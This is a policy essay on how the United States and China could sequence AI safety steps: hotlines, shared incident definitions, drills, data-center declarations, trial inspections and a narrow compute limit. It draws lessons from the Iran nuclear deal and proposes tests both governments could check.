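Before Implementation Day, the European Union adopted a regulation ending its sanctions, but the regulation took effect only when inspectors confirmed that Iran had restricted its uranium enrichment and changed its reactor at Arak. The United States prepared waivers in the same way. Iran could see the finished legal texts before it took these steps, and the sanctions stayed in place until it had taken them.

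The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged whether Iran had completed these steps. Under *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), earlier UN sanctions ended as soon as the Security Council received the agency's report, without another vote, so no government could delay that relief by claiming it was still unsatisfied. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, the agency's report of January 16, 2016, also triggered American and European relief.

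The order worked, but the deal did not last. After Donald Trump first won the presidency, Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* raised doubts about the deal's survival. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began breaking the deal's limits in 2019. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, three weeks before Termination Day. Perry World House reports that, by November 2026, American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear program had not succeeded.

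The order of steps in the Iran nuclear deal may have made it easier for the United States to leave. The first American steps relied on presidential powers, and the White House did not have to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws until Transition Day, eight years later. A new president could therefore quickly reverse much of the sanctions relief. US licenses for AI chips are just as easy to withdraw, so China would have reason to doubt any bargain that offered them in exchange for lasting limits.

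The draft AI treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to make leaving harder. In a defense of the proposal, MIRI explains that a departing country would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large groups of AI chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing that after deciding to leave.

### What is different about AI

AI gives governments more reason than usual to hurry. Even MIRI, whose own scenario has six stages, wants them to start now. Harack and colleagues think verification needs five years of engineering work. Suppose officials spent two years on trust-building exchanges before that work began. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2,200 before the tools were ready, compared with 243 if both tasks began now. After the two extra years, a cluster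 one-ninth the size could do the same work.

A seven-year sequence would also have to continue through the American elections of 2028 and 2032. Asia Society notes that the leadership of US agencies changes substantially every four years, which can keep political will from turning into working cooperation. Perry World House's new project on AI and nuclear weapons accounts for this by looking for measures that different leaders in Washington, as well as Beijing, might accept.

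Long sequences are also fragile because every stage must succeed. If each of six stages has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole sequence has only a 26 percent chance. If an agreement depends on only three of them, its chance rises to 51 percent. Negotiators should therefore require only the stages an agreement depends on. However, this calculation treats the stages as independent, and a crisis over Taiwan could stop them all at once, as when China suspended several kinds of talks in 2022. Working on stages in parallel protects much better against a dispute over one item, such as chips, than against a breakdown in relations.

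Governments can also use a precondition to delay. Experience in Northern Ireland suggests two ways to tell whether they are doing so. One is to ask when the demand first appeared, since a condition added after the other side has made its concession is suspect. The other is to offer a different way of meeting the same concern. A government that wants proof of compliance should accept any reliable method. If it insists on one method, as Washington did before the joint nuclear measurements of 1988, it may be trying to avoid the agreement.

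Signing too early is also dangerous. If leaders agreed to a training cap in the weeks after a disaster, they would be relying on each other's word when suspicion was high. Chatham House acknowledges that some useful tools, such as chips that report where and how they are being used, do not exist at scale. It wants governments to create demand for them now through purchasing and investment. Governments can keep a drafted treaty until they need it, but monitoring tools have to be designed before anyone can install them.

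One partial solution is to prepare a much cruder measure for emergencies. The two governments could agree to switch off their largest data centers for a few days. This would be easier to check than a training cap, because inspectors would only have to confirm that a site was using almost no power, not what its chips were doing. But a shutdown would not stop hidden clusters, and leaders would accept it only briefly because it would interrupt hospitals, banks and everyone else who relies on the data centers.

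### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The most useful thing to find out is how long verification would take to develop. If a trial at a working data center produced a reliable meter within a year, following a strict order would cause little delay. If the first trials failed, governments would have a strong reason to start several designs at once. Trials could begin without either government promising a limit, so even supporters of a strict order should want them early.

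People also disagree about whether talks on limits would harm technical exchanges. MacCarthy and Schonander expect experts to cooperate better when nobody is bargaining. The two governments could test this by creating a small, separate group on limits, then checking whether the same experts still attended the meetings on testing and shared as much as before. The November summit went ahead despite new US chip controls, which is mildly encouraging but only weak evidence about working-level talks.

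The case for crisis readiness depends on how governments react to a serious scare. Researchers can get some evidence from the next large AI incident if they record what each government was willing to discuss before it, a month after it and a year after it. If willingness rises and then fades within months, governments will have to agree on most of a text before a crisis. If the incident mainly produces accusations, governments should first prepare to find out quickly who or what caused an incident.

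## What a staged checklist could contain

No government has adopted the checklist below. It combines steps from earlier proposals, mainly Godek and Elmgren on incidents and Scher and colleagues on declarations and limits, and adds to each step a test that both governments could check. The numbers in the tests are only starting points for negotiators. The first three rows list work that each government has to do at home.

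| Step | Test that it is done | What it depends on | Who objects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over AI companies | The national government has made developers report a practice incident, a large data center and a large training run | Domestic law | Companies; Americans who fear a licensing system | US: state laws, voluntary federal access. China: duties for network operators |
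| An agency that can act on a warning | Hospitals, banks and power companies have instructions within 24 hours of a mock warning | Staff and authority | Probably agencies that want the role themselves | US: partly built. China: no clear lead |
| Approval that outlasts a leader | A law funds the work, and each new leader confirms it within 90 days | Domestic politics | Probably leaders who want a free hand | US: not in place. China: unclear |
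| Named contacts | Each side has given the other two officials and their deputies, on call at all hours | No other step | Nobody publicly | No names published |
| Shared definitions | Officials in each capital separately sort the same 20 past incidents and agree on at least 16 | No other step | Beijing, if Washington alone decides what is serious | Proposed for the November exchange; no text published |
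| Tested incident channel | Each side answers six unannounced drills in a row within 30 minutes | Named contacts; a short list of emergencies | Few; skeptics doubt Beijing would answer | Agreed in September; neither side has said it works |
| Exchange of testing methods | Both sides run one published test on the same open-weight model and compare scores | Technical staff on both sides | Americans who fear helping China catch up | On the US agenda; no exchange announced |
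| Rules for disputes, suspension and withdrawal | Both governments publish the same text and settle a practice dispute within 30 days | No other step | Nobody publicly | None published |
| Declarations of large data centers | Each side lists its sites above 100 megawatts, and satellite images show no others | Legal power over companies | Probably both militaries; Beijing, if lists expose smuggled chips | In neither government's public plans |
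| Advance notice of very large training runs | Every run above 10^27 FLOP that becomes public matches an earlier notice | Legal power over companies; a common way to count computation | Probably developers guarding a lead | In neither government's public plans |
| Trial inspection at one site on each side | Visitors spot at least 95 percent of the training jobs in an unannounced mix, and neither host finds a leak | One named site; an agreed instrument | Probably both countries' security agencies | In neither government's public plans |
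| One narrow verified limit | For 90 days neither inspected site trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the two sides resolve every alarm | A successful trial inspection; dispute rules | The R Street Institute and others who oppose signing limits | None |

### Tests that both sides can check

Two governments can announce a shared definition long before their officials would apply it the same way in an emergency. To test whether they would, an official from each side could separately review the same 20 past incidents and decide whether to call at once, wait for the next meeting or report nothing. Two officials who guessed would agree on about seven of the 20, so agreement on 16 is a demanding target. The ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues classified could make up half the set.

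A case from the US military belongs in the other half. In spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, American special operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, recounts the episode from CNN's reporting. The Pentagon declined to comment. A definition limited to loss of control would exclude this case because no model had escaped.

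The definition also has to exclude most events. Wang cites a British group's count of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July, about ten a day. If each one prompted a call, nobody could treat every call as urgent. Wang also says that the two governments had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that China doesn't want one side to set the threshold alone. If each government sorted the same cases separately, both sides' answers would have equal weight.

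Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, US security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide when a model's cyber abilities call for special review, according to Asia Society. American officials can't share that threshold with Beijing, so they would need a second one for a common definition.

Repeated drills make it harder to pass by luck. Officials who answer 70 percent of calls have a 70 percent chance of passing one drill but only a 12 percent chance of passing six. But even officials who answer 95 percent of calls would miss at least one of six about a quarter of the time, so a failure should lead to another set of drills before anyone alleges bad faith. China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a more serious cyber incident, so the limit for the drills is half an hour, which should allow an American explanation to reach Beijing before the operator's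 report.

Comparing scores is a modest goal for testing methods. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Shared duties of that kind could become another row in the checklist later, but they would depend on a test that gives both countries the same result. Checks before release are on the American agenda, but China's public summary of the dialogue does not list them, according to EconoTimes.

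The first data center lists need only give each site's location and power supply. Satellites can find sites much smaller than 100 megawatts, so each country could check the other's list without sending inspectors. American officials would learn little about chip smuggling from a list without chip types or serial numbers, so Beijing would have one less reason to refuse. Inspectors would need chip counts later, before they could check a nationwide limit.

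Advance notice of training runs is the step most likely to do harm, because in a close race it shows who is ahead. Governments could reduce the harm by naming only the three-month period in which a run will start. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about four months, so even a vague notice could arrive well before the model was finished. No other step relies on these notices, so the two governments could leave them out if the race looks close.

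The trial inspection should be held at an ordinary commercial site, with perhaps 10,000 H100s running models that are already public. The limit that follows would apply only to the two inspected sites. Running at half speed, the chips at such a site would need about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which should be ample time for a power meter to detect the run.

This limit would restrain almost nobody, because the companies could still train whatever they liked elsewhere, so the R Street Institute's fear of one-sided restraint barely applies. But it would show how two governments handle alarms when little is at stake.

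Washington has not offered anything like a limit on two data centers. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue with China as carrying no commitment to slow AI development. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". A limit on two data centers might be small enough to count as a minimum guardrail.

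### What each government has to do at home

Each government could complete the domestic steps without the other's agreement. In the United States, the June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Asia Society notes that some people see even this voluntary arrangement as the start of a licensing system.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could try things first. California can make a company report an incident, but it can't speak for the United States if the Chinese government calls about one. To answer such a call, a federal agency would need a guaranteed right to see the state's reports, or its own power to demand them.

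The United States has made more progress toward an agency that can act on a warning. In July the White House said it would bring together AI developers and companies that run essential services to share software flaws found by AI and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CyberScoop's *AI clearinghouse* reports that a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle has started receiving information about flaws and deciding which to fix first. A mock warning from Beijing would show whether the same people could deal with an AI agent that was still running.

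It is less clear who would take the call. Asia Society expects that coordinating with the other agencies that want a role will stretch Bessent's small Treasury staff. Some of the government's most experienced testers are at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. But it tests them in a top-secret setting, so its experts could share only part of what they know.

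China has many agencies with a partial claim to AI safety but none with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Wang wrote in late September that Beijing had not said who would answer the incident line.

The 2024 Geneva talks did not survive the change from Biden to Trump, which shows the risk of relying on one leader's approval. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. Congress could make the new channel harder to abandon by funding permanent duty officers for it, while letting each president decide what those officers may share.

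### Real dependencies and political choices

A dependency would remain even if both leaders wanted an agreement. By that test, the links people draw between these steps divide as follows:

| Link | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts before drills | Dependency | Somebody has to answer |
| Full definitions before the channel opens | Political choice | A short list of emergencies is enough to start |
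| Legal power before national declarations | Dependency | A government can't reliably list what companies need not tell it |
| National declarations before a trial inspection | Political choice | The inspectors need only one named site |
| Trial inspection before a verified limit | Dependency | Nobody yet knows how well the instruments work at a real site |
| Dispute rules before a verified limit | Dependency | False alarms happen even between friends |
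| National declarations before a country-wide limit | Dependency | Inspectors can't check chips they don't know about |
| A promise not to use declarations to enforce chip controls | Political choice | The list works without it, though Beijing may refuse to hand one over |
| Lifting chip controls before talks | Political choice | The 2026 talks went ahead with the controls in place |
| A bigger American lead before limits | Political choice | Its purpose is to make China willing |

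Eight of the twelve steps don't depend on any of the others, so governments could start them in the same week. They are the three domestic steps, the contacts, the definitions, the exchange of testing methods, the dispute rules and the trial inspection. Staged plans usually put inspections after national declarations, but the trial can start before them. Declarations matter for finding hidden sites, while the trial only has to show whether an instrument works at a site the host has chosen.

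Steps that start at the same time may finish at different times. Officials could exchange names in a day, but engineers and security agencies might argue about one meter for a year, which is a good reason to begin the inspection work early.

The other four steps have preconditions. Drills require contacts, while declarations and training notices require legal power over companies. The site limit requires a successful inspection and a way to settle disputes.

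### Partial completion, backsliding and missed deadlines

Many of these steps could stay partly complete for years. The simplest rule is that a later step can begin once the parts it depends on are finished, even if other parts are not. If China lists nine of its ten largest sites, the two countries can still inspect one of the nine, but a limit on the whole country has to wait until the tenth is listed. Governments should also record results separately for each country, because a joint "incomplete" would hide which of them had done the work.

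A pass should expire, because staff leave and new data centers open. It might last six months for the channel and a year for declarations. When a pass lapses, only the steps that depend on it would pause. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle what happens when a government fails to report an incident. A lapsed pass is a mild consequence that both sides could accept beforehand. Sanctions would be stronger, but they would give officials a reason to hide the next incident.

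Neither government has announced that the November exchange took place, so they already have a deadline to account for. A sensible rule would give them 14 days after a missed date to publish the reason and a new date, while everything else continued. The Miami summit in mid-December would be a convenient time to do this. If they also missed the new date, the matter would go to the two leaders.

The checklist needs a rule for suspension because the AI talks are tied to trade, and a new tariff dispute could end them. Either government should be able to suspend meetings and inspections with written notice, but the contacts and the incident channel should stay open during any dispute. Either side could easily break this promise, but having made it would at least make it harder for that government to present its silence as routine.

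Drills need no judge, because both sides have a record of the call, but an inspection might need a panel to decide whether it succeeded. Each government could name one expert, and those two could choose a third from another country. If the panel could not agree within 30 days, the inspection would count as failed and the unrelated steps would continue.

Either side could withdraw from the site limit on 30 days' notice, and the meters would keep running until the last day. A country-wide limit would need a much longer notice period, since the other side would need time to restart the training it had given up.

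### When a drill goes unanswered

Suppose the channel has passed its first six drills and the site limit is under way. An American duty officer makes an unannounced drill call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, Beijing time. The Chinese duty officer doesn't answer within 30 minutes, and the deputy doesn't answer either. Five hours later, the Chinese embassy explains that the officer was not allowed to pick up without a superior's approval.

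The channel loses its pass at once. Until it passes again, both governments should plan for emergencies as if it did not exist, and use their embassies and the defense phone line instead. American officials should stop treating silence on the channel as a sign that nothing has gone wrong in China. Any countries about to join the channel would have to wait.

Almost everything else continues. The experts can keep sorting past incidents and comparing test scores, and work on domestic laws and data center lists doesn't involve the line. The trial inspection can go ahead because inspectors and hosts are in the same building.

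The site limit also continues, but only because it is high enough to leave time to go through an embassy. If a meter raised an alarm, a forbidden run would still need most of its 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same chips would need only 28 hours, and the two governments would have good reason to pause the arrangement until the phone line was staffed.

Beijing would then have 14 days to give its duty officers standing permission to answer, and a new set of six drills would follow. If Chinese officials had ignored the call on purpose, say in protest over an arms sale to Taiwan, they would have broken the rule that keeps the channel open. More drills would not help, and only the leaders could deal with the breach.

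If governments instead used a strict sequence, following the scenario by Scher and colleagues, and had to finish the secure lines before starting trial verification, one sleeping or over-cautious officer could hold up every trial. Even without that rule, critics in Washington would probably want to cancel the other steps after such a failure. They might have reasons, but cancelling would be a political choice.

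### When other states should join

Other countries need warnings from the start. The break-in at Australia's health statistics service showed that the first country to need a warning may be neither China nor the United States. The two governments could promise to warn any affected country at once, even while only they take part in drills.

Other governments should see the definitions in draft, because they will be harder to change once officials have trained on them. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice. Full membership of the channel can wait until the United States and China have passed their own drills. A new member would then take the same drills and need its own agency that can act on a warning.

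Declarations meant to cover all the chips a country's companies use would require other states to take part. A list of sites inside China, for example, would omit the chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia. Malaysia and other host countries would therefore have to declare their large data centers before anyone could check whether Chinese or American companies were complying with a worldwide limit.

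The timing of limits on training depends on how quickly others could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint US–China pause a couple of years before the next country did. These are rough guesses and already a year old. They suggest that the two countries could start a limit on their own but not keep it for long without others joining.

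Compute thresholds will need to change often, and each new member with a veto would make the rules harder to change. The draft treaty lets its two-member council grow, but Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say over changes. A country could join a step and undergo its tests years before getting a vote on the rules.
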